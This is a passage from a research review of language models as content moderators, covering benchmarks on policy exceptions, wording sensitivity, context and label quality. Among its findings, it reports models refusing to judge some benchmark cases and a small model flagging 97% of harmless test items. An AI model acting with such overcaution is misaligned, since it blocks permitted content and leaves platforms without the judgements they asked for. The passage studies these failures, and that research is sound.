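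Later work suggests that strong models now handle the plainest cases well. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) tests models on pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. In 72 of the pairs, one sentence reports calling a woman a slur and the other says that doing so is wrong. A model gets credit only if it labels both correctly. The best simple classifier failed on nearly one pair in five, mainly by missing insults. A leading language model got every item right, but its score is an upper limit because the model was used to help write the test and the sentences follow clean templates. Real counter-speech can be sarcastic or leave its disapproval unstated.

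### When wording stands in for meaning

Before platforms could give a language model a written policy, many bought moderation services that scored text on the provider's own categories. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five of these services in 2024. Most of the services both missed hateful text and flagged acceptable text, and which error they made depended on whether the hatred was explicit.

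Perspective, a Google tool, missed 75% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen and wrongly flagged 1% of the acceptable ones. ToxiGen is a partly machine-written dataset whose hateful texts mostly avoid slurs. On HateXplain, a set of short posts with explicit language, Perspective missed 21% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 42% of the acceptable ones. Google's other service wrongly flagged 77% of the acceptable posts in that set.

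Two of the researchers then read a sample of about 2,000 errors and assigned causes. Among the false positives, neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 6% to 27% of the causes, depending on the service, and counter-speech made up 6% to 9%. Implicit hatred caused 19% to 28% of the false negatives. Some of the errors were probably not errors, since the two readers sometimes disagreed with the dataset's label. Poorly chosen thresholds may explain others. None of the services was given a platform's policy to apply, so their error rates don't carry over to models that are.

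Models still rely on surface wording. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments as toxic or not, using the same definitions that human raters had used. Among comments that most human raters considered harmless, the model flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

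Comments full of "you" might be more heated, so the researchers also tested comments in which they changed only the pronouns. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". All seven language models in the study flagged comments with "you" too often. Insults often use the second person, so "you" is a useful clue to harassment, but the word by itself is not evidence of an insult.

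### What the model is not shown

Sometimes a post does not contain the evidence that the rule requires, often because that evidence is in the surrounding conversation. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 50 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful but human annotators had judged safe. Many were replies that the annotators had read without the thread, so they could not judge tone or intent. Bluesky's label may have been right in these cases. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) grouped messages from the children's gaming platform into 50-line conversations because the same message can be small talk or part of an attempt to groom a child.

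When a prompt includes the thread, models may not use it as people do. Yue and Vance measured how much more often a reply was toxic when the comment it answered was toxic. According to human raters who saw only the replies, it was 2.48 times as often. The ratio rose to 3.36 for raters who also saw the earlier comment, but it fell for all the language models when they saw that comment. The earlier comment apparently helped people recognise hostility that the reply alone did not reveal.

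Who wrote a post may matter as much as the thread it appears in, because some communities have reclaimed slurs that others used against them. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people from the affected communities about 300 posts containing one of three slurs. The annotators considered whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. Even these annotators agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 across the three slurs.

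*Policy Over Purpose* tested eight models on the same posts. Cohen's kappa between each model and the annotators' majority was between −0.10 and 0.30, and for the n-word it was at or below zero for nearly every model. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time, and only two systems did better, both after receiving definitions. Models trained for moderation were not consistently better or worse than the others, so the results did not support the audit's hypothesis that such training makes models worse at this task. The low kappa values are partly due to the considerable disagreement among the annotators themselves.

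ShieldGemma, one of the moderation models, shows that a policy can help little when the model doesn't know who is speaking. Adding a sentence that allows reclaimed language lowered its average estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, largely because the model had been too strict before.

Dialect and language cause further errors. In Hartmann and colleagues' analysis, dialects such as African American English accounted for up to 7% of the causes of false positives. Yadav and Bhardwaj cite a 2024 test in which a language model, given no examples, correctly classified 54% of 100 Hinglish YouTube comments as misogynistic or not, while flagging none of them would have scored 75%. The sample is small and the model is old, but Meta employees have also reported errors in languages other than English.

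Neumann and colleagues argue that a policy prompt alone cannot make up for the context a model lacks. The same words mean different things in different communities, and those meanings change. Moderators keep up by discussing hard cases and hearing appeals, while a model relies on a record of how people used language in the past. They also worry that communities will write rules that a model can apply instead of the rules they want. They conclude that models should only assist human moderators.

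A platform can partly address this problem by adding the thread, the author's profile or a glossary of local slang to the prompt. The prompt that Liu and colleagues used at Meta already had room for account details. Reviewers at large platforms often know little about the communities they moderate, so replacing them with a model may lose less than the argument implies. The argument is stronger for communities that moderate themselves. A volunteer on the neighbourhood forum might know that the person complaining about Dan runs a rival bike shop, which a model couldn't learn from the policy, however it was worded.

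## Applying exceptions, conditions and new definitions in long policies

A model can also go wrong when the prompt contains all the evidence it needs, because one rule in a policy can change the effect of another. Suppose the neighbourhood forum replaces its policy with these four rules:

> 1. Do not insult a named person.
> 2. Do not recommend a tradesperson without saying how you know them.
> 3. If a post reviews work that the writer paid for, rule 1 does not apply, but the post must say what was wrong with the work or it breaks rule 3.
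> 4. If a post recommends someone for electrical work, it must say both how you know them and whether they are licensed, or it breaks rule 2.

Rule 3 is an exception that can cancel a violation of rule 1, and rule 4 is a condition that can create a violation of rule 2.

| Post | Rules 1 and 2 read alone | Whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| "Dan is useless. I paid him to fix my brakes and they still squeal." | Breaks rule 1 | Allowed |
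| "Dan is useless. I paid him £40 for a repair and I want my money back." | Breaks rule 1 | Breaks rule 3 |
| "My cousin Priya rewired our kitchen. I'd recommend her to anyone." | Allowed | Breaks rule 2 |

A model that stopped after the first two rules would be wrong about all three posts, although it would still remove the second one.

### The SafePyramid benchmark

The largest test of this skill is *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne. It contains 1,000 fictional conversations between a user and a chatbot, covering 10 domains such as privacy and fraud. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies with 61,699 distinct rules. The model reads a conversation and one policy, then lists every rule the chatbot broke.

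| Level | Content of the policy | Average rules per policy | Average rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rules that a model can judge one at a time | 16.1 | 5.5 |
| 1 | The same rules, plus exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 6.3 |
| 2 | Rules, exceptions and conditions that use the terms of an invented framework | 33.0 | 6.8 |

About half of the level 0 rules are distractors, which concern the topic of the conversation but forbid something the chatbot did not do.

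In one conversation, a start-up founder wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time. At level 0, the chatbot breaks six rules, including one against offering anonymisation as a way around consent. At level 1, an exception allows this if the conversation has named a strict privacy law and the chatbot warns that anonymising data may not replace consent. The chatbot gave this warning, so it no longer breaks that rule.

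A condition, by contrast, adds a violation of a rule about sample code. At level 0, the chatbot may provide code if it also tells the user to consult a professional, which it did. At level 1, because the founder mentioned a tight deadline, the chatbot must also warn of legal penalties for using the code before sorting out consent, which it did not do. Over the whole policy, exceptions remove three of the six original violations, but in two of those cases the chatbot fails to meet the duties that replace the original ones. Conditions add two more violations. The correct answer now lists seven broken rules, only three of which were in the level 0 answer.

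In Level 2, the model judges the same conversation under a fictional "Operational Guidance Containment Protocol". A conversation enters "Lapsed Standing" once the chatbot has given ready-to-use technical material and the user has revealed that the business is unregistered. From then on, the chatbot must not give any more of that material. The definition is not in the model's training data, so the model has to take it from the prompt and track the conversation's status turn by turn.

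The table gives the share of cases in which each model listed exactly the right rules. The last two models are OpenAI's policy-following models.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4% | 29.6% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.8% | 30.1% | 10.6% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 45.4% | 30.6% | 12.4% |
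| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| Hunyuan HY3 Preview | 39.2% | 31.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 51.9% | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.7% | 20.3% | 6.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

Zhang and colleagues rank GPT-5.5 first because they average exact and near matches, but Claude Opus 4.7 had more exact matches at levels 0 and 2. The scores exclude cases a model refused to judge, which slightly favours GPT-5.5 because it refused the most cases (7.9%).

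The two models trained specifically to follow policies almost never found the right set once rules affected one another. This does not show that the training caused the problem, because these models are probably much smaller than the leading general-purpose models, and the study did not test the models they were built from.

### How strict exact matching is

One wrong decision about one rule makes the whole answer wrong, so long policies produce low scores even when a model is usually right about each rule. If a model judges each of K rules correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, then

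P(exact match) = a^K, so a = P(exact match)^(1/K)

For GPT-5.5 this gives:

| Level | Exact matches | K | Implied accuracy per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0% | 16.1 | 96.2% |
| 1 | 35.3% | 28.7 | 96.4% |
| 2 | 12.9% | 33.0 | 94.0% |

Errors may not be independent, since a confusing conversation can cause several at once. The benchmark's second measure allows a check that does not assume independence. It divides the number of errors by the number of rules that appear in the model's answer, the reference answer or both. GPT-5.5 scored 10.3% at level 0, 15.3% at level 1 and 30.8% at level 2. Given the average number of broken rules, these scores correspond to an accuracy per rule of about 96% at levels 0 and 1, and between 91% and 94% at level 2.

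GPT-5.5 was therefore about as accurate per rule at level 1 as at level 0, and its fall from 54% to 35% came mostly from having more rules to judge. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to exceptions and conditions, which is only partly right. Conditions are easy items because the correct answer never includes one (failing a condition counts as breaking the rule it modifies), and GPT-5.5 rarely listed one by mistake at level 1. Without these items, about seven per policy, its implied error rate per rule rises from 3.8% at level 0 to 4.7% at level 1, which is a real increase but much smaller than the headline scores suggest. Grok 4.3 had more trouble, with its error rate rising from 3.9% to 5.6% even with the easy items included.

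An accuracy of 96% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a model that listed no rules would be correct on 66% of the rules at level 0 and 78% at level 1.

Whether exact matching is too strict depends on what the platform needs. A typical conversation breaks five or more rules, so a model could miss one and still correctly block the chatbot's answer. GPT-5.5 gets 84.8%, 74.6% and 44.5% on a looser score, which in most cases allows one missing rule and one extra rule. But a platform that tells users which rule they broke, or sets penalties by rule, needs something closer to the exact answer.

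Mistakes in the reference labels may also account for some of the measured errors. Language models wrote the policies, and three models voted on each label. Experts who reviewed a random sample agreed with the models more than 90% of the time. If 1% of the rule labels were wrong, and the errors were spread evenly, 15% of the level 0 answers and 28% of the level 2 answers would contain at least one mistake.

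One label in the start-up conversation is open to dispute. A level 1 exception requires the chatbot to warn that a boss's claim to have authorised something needs independent legal verification. The chatbot said that "authority claims like that need verification" and told the user to consult a professional, but the reference label still marks the exception as broken.

### Where the mistakes come from

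At level 0, rules that directly settle the case caused most of the errors, often more than 90%, while distractors caused few. In a sample of GPT-5.5's mistakes, Zhang and colleagues found that 54% of those on directly relevant rules came from matching words without checking what the rule forbids. In one case, the rule forbids suggesting that an AI could earn co-authorship by writing a lot of text. The chatbot had said that some people might argue for this but that journals do not allow it, and GPT-5.5 counted this as a violation. It treated a view the chatbot had only reported as the chatbot's own, like the models that confuse mentioning a slur with using one.

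On distractors, GPT-5.5's most common mistake was to ignore a qualifier. For example, one rule forbids giving "exact" deletion deadlines for biometric data, but GPT-5.5 called it a violation when the chatbot suggested deleting the data "after the event, perhaps".

At level 1, exceptions became the largest source of errors for most models. GPT-5.5 often applied an exception whose trigger was not met, which accounted for 43% of the exception errors in the sample. In one case, the exception covered users who asked only about the ethics of balancing religious freedom against child welfare. The user asked about that in one turn but asked for practical moderation criteria in others. GPT-5.5 applied the exception based on that one turn.

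Conditions caused more trouble at level 2, where GPT-5.5 listed a condition as a broken rule in its own right in 26% of cases, up from 2% at level 1. In the forum policy, this would be like saying the post about Priya breaks rule 4 instead of rule 2. Some of these errors are only about which rule number to write down and would not change a decision to remove content. But GPT-5.5 mostly got the numbers right at level 1, with the same kind of conditions and the same instructions, so the unfamiliar framework does seem to have made it less accurate.

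Many of these mistakes were about whether a rule's trigger was met, but models can also go wrong when combining rules that are simple one by one, especially when one exception overrides another. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about a fictional law for certifying spacecraft. The researchers repeated the seven questions it had missed ten times each, and it got them wrong every time. By April, the model with the same name was wrong on only 1.5% of the questions. The researchers work for a company that sells a rule engine as an alternative to language models, so they had little reason to play down the failures.

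To fix the March errors, they tried a prompt that told the model to check each exemption separately. This reduced the number of eligible applicants it rejected from seven to four, but the model also approved 20 applicants who were not eligible, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. A platform that tells a model to pay more attention to exceptions could similarly cause the model to excuse real violations.

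### Breaking the task into steps

Zhang and colleagues also asked models about one rule at a time, giving them only the parts of the policy relevant to that rule, and combined the answers into a list. The table shows exact matches first for models given the whole policy, then for models asked about one rule at a time.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% → 47.8% | 35.3% → 51.5% | 12.9% → 12.1% |
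| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% → 46.5% | 2.0% → 42.3% | 0.2% → 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% → 37.5% | 2.3% → 28.4% | 0.0% → 5.2% |

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model went from almost total failure at level 1 to beating GPT-5.5's score on the whole policy, so it could evidently apply an exception once the exception was placed next to the rule it modified. Three other guard models could only be tested one rule at a time, and they did much worse. FlexGuard matched exactly in 26.7%, 6.2% and 1.4% of cases on the three levels. DynaGuard-8B matched in 6.5% at level 0 and almost none at higher levels, and ShieldLM got almost nothing right at any level.

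The paper concludes that reading the full policy is less of an obstacle for leading models, because GPT-5.5's average score for exact and near matches barely changed. But that average combines a 6-point loss at level 0 with a 13-point gain at level 1, so GPT-5.5 also benefited where rules depended on one another. A platform could sort its rules this way once and reuse the result for every post, since the links between rules do not depend on the content. It would still have to pay for a separate judgement on each rule, about 29 per conversation at level 1.

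Agentic set-ups, in which a model works in steps and checks its results with software tools, also helped most with linked rules. On a sample of 900 cases, running Claude Opus 4.7 inside Anthropic's Claude Code raised its exact-match rate at level 1 from 33.3% to 41.1%. Its scores at levels 0 and 2 rose by no more than a point, though it made far fewer individual errors at level 2. Two such set-ups raised GPT-5.4's score by 4 to 6 points at level 1 and lowered it slightly at level 0. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason made little difference at level 0 but raised its combined score for exact and near matches by 5.5 points at level 1 and 14.5 at level 2.

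### From chatbot rules to platform policies

SafePyramid's rules restrict what a chatbot may tell a user, whereas social media policies restrict what people may post. It also has no human scores for comparison, and even its longest prompts are far shorter than Meta's policy of more than 26,000 words. Few real policy writers would want some of its exceptions, such as the one in the start-up conversation where pressure from a boss lifts a ban on helping to avoid consent. A model biased towards sensible rules is at a disadvantage here, though the same bias might help it on a real platform.

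Level 2 results are even harder to apply to a real platform, because platforms often add new definitions but rarely define a whole vocabulary from scratch. The drop in scores from level 1 also has several possible causes, since the paper describes level 2 as the level 1 policy in new terms, but its quality checklist also required different triggers and logic. The invented definitions are also more precise than many real ones. *Policy Over Purpose* argues that moderating reclaimed slurs requires a judgement of context that no definition in a prompt can supply, and level 2 does not test this.

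*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller benchmark that includes a human comparison. It uses 93 rules, and 92 links between them, extracted from the public policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. It tested ten image-reading models on 2,166 image-text pairs about nudity, dangerous behaviour and injury.

In one task, models read a policy passage and identified how its rules relate, for example whether one overrides another or must be satisfied before another applies. The best model, Gemini 3.1, had a macro-F1 of 64.8%, compared with 86.7% for two trained experts on a subset of the items. The three leading models scored between 63% and 73% on overrides, which include exceptions. LLaVAGuard-7B, a safety model, was the best at recognising forbidden content but scored zero on overrides, while a general-purpose model of the same size scored 38%. Training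 a model to spot harm evidently does not teach it how rules interact. These scores are based on only 92 links between rules, so small differences mean little. A model might also apply an exception correctly even if it cannot classify the link.

In another task, closer to actual moderation, the researchers took cases that a moderator could not settle without knowing the audience or the purpose, such as medical education, and wrote versions that supplied different answers. Claude Opus 4.6 had a macro-F1 of 67.1% on the individual versions, but it got every version right in only 34.7% of cases. The best model did so in 35.4%, and the experts in 84.2%. This measure is as strict as exact matching in SafePyramid, but here the experts were scored the same way, so strictness alone cannot explain the gap. The gap is the clearest evidence in either benchmark that models are worse than trained people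 at changing a verdict when an exception or condition requires it.

### Wording, order and format

A model can reach different verdicts when the same rules are worded or formatted differently. At Spotify, Palla and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on 2,115 playlist requests that the company's moderators had labelled. They rewrote the policy in several styles, keeping the meaning as close as possible. Accuracy was highest with a version that used bullet points and sections, and lowest with a wordy version. Changing the file format from plain text to XML, YAML or JSON also changed accuracy.

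Such changes may not show up in average accuracy. Accuracy was 78.9% with a version that had altered punctuation and 79.0% with a concise version, but the verdicts on some requests differed between the two. A platform that tidied up its policy and then checked only average accuracy would conclude that nothing had changed, even though some users would get different decisions.

The order of the rules has a similar effect. When Li and colleagues shuffled the rules, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B with reasoning barely changed, but its verdicts on individual items were only 89% consistent across orders. Without reasoning, its consistency was 80%, and that of GuardReasoner-3B, a specialised model, was 66%. These models are small, and larger ones may be more consistent.

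Models sometimes change their verdicts even when nothing in the prompt changes, so a fair test has to subtract this background noise. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* does so with

excess flips = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change when the same prompt runs again

Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the policy's meaning. The table shows the excess flips for three kinds of rewrite, along with the background noise.

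| Model | Same prompt again | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved to the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% |

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four smaller models. In one case, an agent had refused a clearly illegal request, and a model changed its verdict after the move even though the exception was irrelevant. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only leading model in the test, changed its verdicts no more often when the prompt was edited than when it stayed the same. Better models may therefore avoid the wording problem, but GPT-5.6 Sol still changed 6.3% of its verdicts with an unchanged prompt.

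These rates come from judging records of AI agents at work against a short general policy. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so the rates probably overstate how often verdicts would change on a platform's ordinary posts, but they may be a better guide to borderline ones.

Small models can be far less stable. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless items in XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution. Rewording the instruction lowered the rate to 49%, and just swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" lowered it to 33%. On a test of ethical judgements, the same swap made Gemma-2-9B, which had flagged too much, miss 46% of violations. An error rate measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how such a model will behave with another.

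Palla and colleagues recommend testing a policy in several plausible formats before using it, and recording every change to the prompt and the reason for it. The record would help a platform explain why two similar posts got different decisions, but only if it also included the model version, because the spacecraft results changed within a month while the prompt and the model's name stayed the same.

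## How the correct answer for a borderline case is established

Who supplies the reference label hardly matters for a clear post, because nearly everyone would give the same one, but it can decide whether a model is counted as wrong on a borderline post. Suppose the neighbourhood forum has two owners, Ana and Ben, and Ana would remove the post that calls Dan useless while Ben would leave it up. A model that allows the post is counted as wrong if Ana wrote the labels and right if Ben did.

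### Who supplies the label

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) ranks sources of labels by how far a platform can trust them. The people who wrote the policy come first, because they know what they meant. Below them are specialists with long training in the policy, then experienced reviewers who check other people's work, and finally the large teams of ordinary reviewers, along with models. Specialists' labels are expensive, so Pinterest has them label a small golden set and scores other labels against it.

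Even specialists disagree. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts used a written rubric to judge whether AI models' answers were politically neutral, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for neutrality and 0.65 for the direction of any political lean. The second figure is just below the researchers' minimum of 0.67. The experts judged chatbot answers rather than posts, but applying a rubric is a similar task in both cases.

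Academic researchers often rely on crowd workers, who label items online for small payments. In *LionGuard* (2024), a project to detect locally specific harmful content, the workers received detailed instructions with examples, but they all agreed on whether a text was safe only 52.9% of the time. When the workers were unanimous and the language models were too, the two groups gave the same label in over 90% of cases. A test that kept only texts with unanimous labels would have made the models look accurate, largely because it would have excluded the borderline texts.

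Trained professional reviewers also make many mistakes near the line. Pinterest publishes only differences from a single reviewer's scores, but these show the minimum share of violations the reviewer missed. On its golden set for adult content, one Gemini 2.5 Flash configuration had a recall 22.6 percentage points higher than a single reviewer's, though its false positive rate was also 57 points higher. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so the reviewer must have missed at least 22.6% of the violations. A majority vote of three reviewers raised recall by only 4 points. If a single reviewer missed 22.6% and the misses were independent, voting would have raised recall by nearly 10 points, so the reviewers probably tended to miss the same items. Pinterest deliberately adds edge cases to its golden sets, so reviewers presumably do better on ordinary content.

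For *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024), researchers used Google's public policies to relabel 500 comments that the company's raters had already labelled. They disputed at most 2% of the labels on comments the raters had judged to be violations, but 8% of the labels on comments the raters had allowed. They could not decide on another 15% of the allowed comments without more context. For example, "Shoot that dirtbag horse!" might be a threat or a comment about a video game. The raters had seen the surrounding conversation and had more training than the researchers, so some of the disputed labels may have been right.

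Panels of models are much cheaper. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), also from Pinterest, compares a majority vote of three models with a single trained reviewer in two policy areas. The panel's F1 was 1.8 and 0.6 points lower than the reviewer's, while a vote of three human reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher. The paper presents voting as a way to close most of the gap between models and a human reviewer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro alone had a higher F1 than the panel in both areas, and a slightly higher one than the reviewer. The panel's advantage over Gemini was fewer false positives.

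A label from a single model can also depend on chance. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a small toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model. Across four datasets, 34% of the texts got conflicting labels from at least two of these versions.

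That figure grows as more versions are compared. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of texts, and on the contested texts the typical split was about 30 versions to 5, so the researchers' comparison with a judge flipping a coin overstates the randomness. The versions disagreed most on texts that had divided human annotators, but also on some that had not. These classifiers were small and had no policy to apply. The result still matters for reference labels, because choosing one of several equally accurate models as the labeller also decides the "correct" answer for some posts. A vote among versions would remove much of this randomness but keep any mistakes that most of them share.

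The remaining source of correct answers is the platform's record of past decisions. These decisions are plentiful and come from real moderation, but they include moderators' mistakes, and the reason for a decision may not be visible in the post.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who both allow almost everything will agree most of the time even if they never recognise the same violation. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

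κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them finds a violation. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The table shows two sets of 100 posts on which the reviewers agree equally often.

| | Each reviewer flags 50 posts | Each reviewer flags 10 posts |
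|---|---|---|
| Both flag the post | 45 | 5 |
| Only one reviewer flags it | 10 | 10 |
| Both allow it | 45 | 85 |
| Agreement (pₒ) | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance (pₑ) | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

When each reviewer flags 10 posts, the two agree on only 5 of the 15 posts that either one flagged. Raw agreement is still 90% because it also counts the posts that neither flagged, so kappa is a better measure of this disagreement.

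Annotators can agree on almost every post and still have a low kappa. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators labelled tweets in several languages. They agreed on whether a tweet was a scam more than 97% of the time, and equally often on whether it was adult content. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, averaged 0.71 across languages for adult content but only 0.25 for scams, which were rare and harder to label consistently. For the main question, whether a tweet was hateful, it was 0.50. In the study by Majumdar and colleagues, annotators of Bluesky posts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, but many of those posts were clear cases. Kappa values are hard to compare unless the samples contain similar shares of violations and of borderline posts.

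### When Reddit moderators overrule one another

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of disagreement in real moderation. The researchers collected 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 Reddit communities that publish their moderation logs. Most of the communities discuss politics or other controversial subjects. The researchers counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on it.

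Each disputed case involves at least two actions, so the 578,000 disputed actions concern at most 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments, or about 8%. The paper's figure of one case in seven is the disputed share of all actions (13.5%), which is higher because most content in the logs has only one action.

In 87% of disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a human acted last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. One bot removed a comment whose author jokingly called themselves a "europoor", because the word matched a filter for racism. Only 8% of the sequences began and ended with a human, which would mean that human moderators openly overruled one another on less than 1% of comments. However, the paper also attributes 54% of the disputed actions to cases that involved only humans, which is hard to reconcile with the 8% figure. Either way, the log understates disagreement, because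 it records a dispute only if another moderator looks at the comment and reverses the decision.

Disputes were less common over spam and formatting than over trolling, harassment and brigading, in which users from one community enter another as a group to disrupt it. The rules against these last three depend on intent.

To test models, Alipour and colleagues drew 1,000 cases from each community, half of them disputed, and treated the last recorded action as correct. They gave each model the comment along with the community's description and rules. The table gives macro-F1, on which random guessing would score at most about 0.5.

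| Model | No dispute, humans only | Humans disagreed | Dispute involving a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The models did no better than guessing on comments where human moderators had disagreed. They did not do much better where no moderator had disagreed, which suggests a problem with the labels or the missing context as well as with the models. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put a whole thread under review. If the test sample includes comments removed this way, some may have broken no rule, and a model that reads only the comment can't predict their removal.

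The researchers also measured how much the text of each comment helps to predict the final decision:

PVI = log₂ P(decision | comment) − log₂ P(decision)

Suppose moderators removed half of the comments. If a classifier reads a removed comment and estimates an 80% chance of removal, the comment's pointwise V-information (PVI) is +0.68. If the classifier estimates a 20% chance, the PVI is −1.32, which means the text was misleading. PVI was lower where human moderators had disagreed.

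The evidence doesn't establish Alipour and colleagues' conclusion that these cases are inherently difficult and that more capable models may not be enough. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a small model from 2019, and was given only the comment. The six models tested were also much less capable than the leading ones. More importantly, PVI would also be low if the final decision depended largely on which moderator happened to act last. On average, moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had served 51 days longer than that colleague. The researchers interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues, but 51 days is a small difference among moderators whose start dates span years.

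### Unclear policies and readers' mistakes

People can disagree about a post because the policy is unclear or because one of them has misread it. Ana and Ben have both read the forum's policy correctly, but they disagree because it does not settle whether its exception for criticism of services covers the post calling Dan useless. If Ana also removed a post that said "Dan's repair was useless", she would probably have overlooked the exception. Showing her the exception should change her mind about that post but not about the original one.

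Agreement statistics alone cannot separate these causes. Tian and colleagues treat a low kappa as a sign that either the policy is ambiguous or the training has failed. If reviewers agree with one another but not with the golden set, they probably share a misunderstanding and should be retrained on that rule. Somebody has to look at the item to find the cause of a particular error. At Pinterest, specialists examine widely seen items that repeatedly appear as violations in the daily samples, and classify them as cases of unclear policy, new kinds of threat, or false detections. They find that a model's false positives are usually borderline content and seldom harmless. Pinterest still counts them as errors because its measurements are meant to follow the written policy.

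When a model's answer differs from the label, whether the model is wrong depends on why they differ. If the policy settles the case and the label follows it, the model has failed to apply the policy. If the person who wrote the label misread the policy, the model may be right and the label needs correcting. If the policy is unclear, the label and the model's answer are both choices, and it is fair to mark the model's answer as an error only if the prompt included the decision that settled the question.

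The prompt often leaves out such decisions. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *Setting Up a Content Moderator for Success* describes how platforms translate a policy into separate enforcement guidelines before reviewers use it. Chakrabarti and colleagues add that these guidelines tend to grow as their writers try to cover more edge cases. A case that the public policy leaves open may therefore have a definite answer in the guidelines. A model that receives only the public policy may get such a case wrong, but that error is weak evidence of how well it reads policies.

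### How label errors limit a score

Even an excellent model scores poorly against bad labels. Suppose that each item is either a violation or not, that a share e of the labels is wrong, and that the model is wrong on a share m of the items. If their errors are independent, the model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)(1 − m) + e × m

If both shares are 10%, agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, although the model is right 90% of the time. A perfect model would score 90%. Someone who knows e can recover the model's true accuracy:

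accuracy = (agreement − e) / (1 − 2e) = (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.90

Label errors also make models look more alike. If 30% of the labels on borderline posts are wrong, a model that judges 90% of those posts correctly scores 66% and one that judges 70% correctly scores 58%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy appears as 8 points.

If a model makes some of the same mistakes as the labels, its score is too high. If it made exactly the same mistakes, it would score 100%. This is a particular risk when models wrote the labels, as in *GMP* and SafePyramid.

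When violations are rare, a few wrong labels can badly distort measured recall. If 100 of 10,000 posts are violations and 1% of the labels are wrong in each direction, 99 real violations and 99 allowed posts will be labeled as violations. A perfect model flags only the real ones, so its measured recall is 50%.

The same problem affects a platform's estimate of how common violations are, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* uses a standard correction:

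true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the labeller's recall and f is its false positive rate. In the example, the measured share is 1.98%, r is 99% and f is 1%, which gives the true share of 1%. The correction fixes the total but does not identify which posts are mislabelled.

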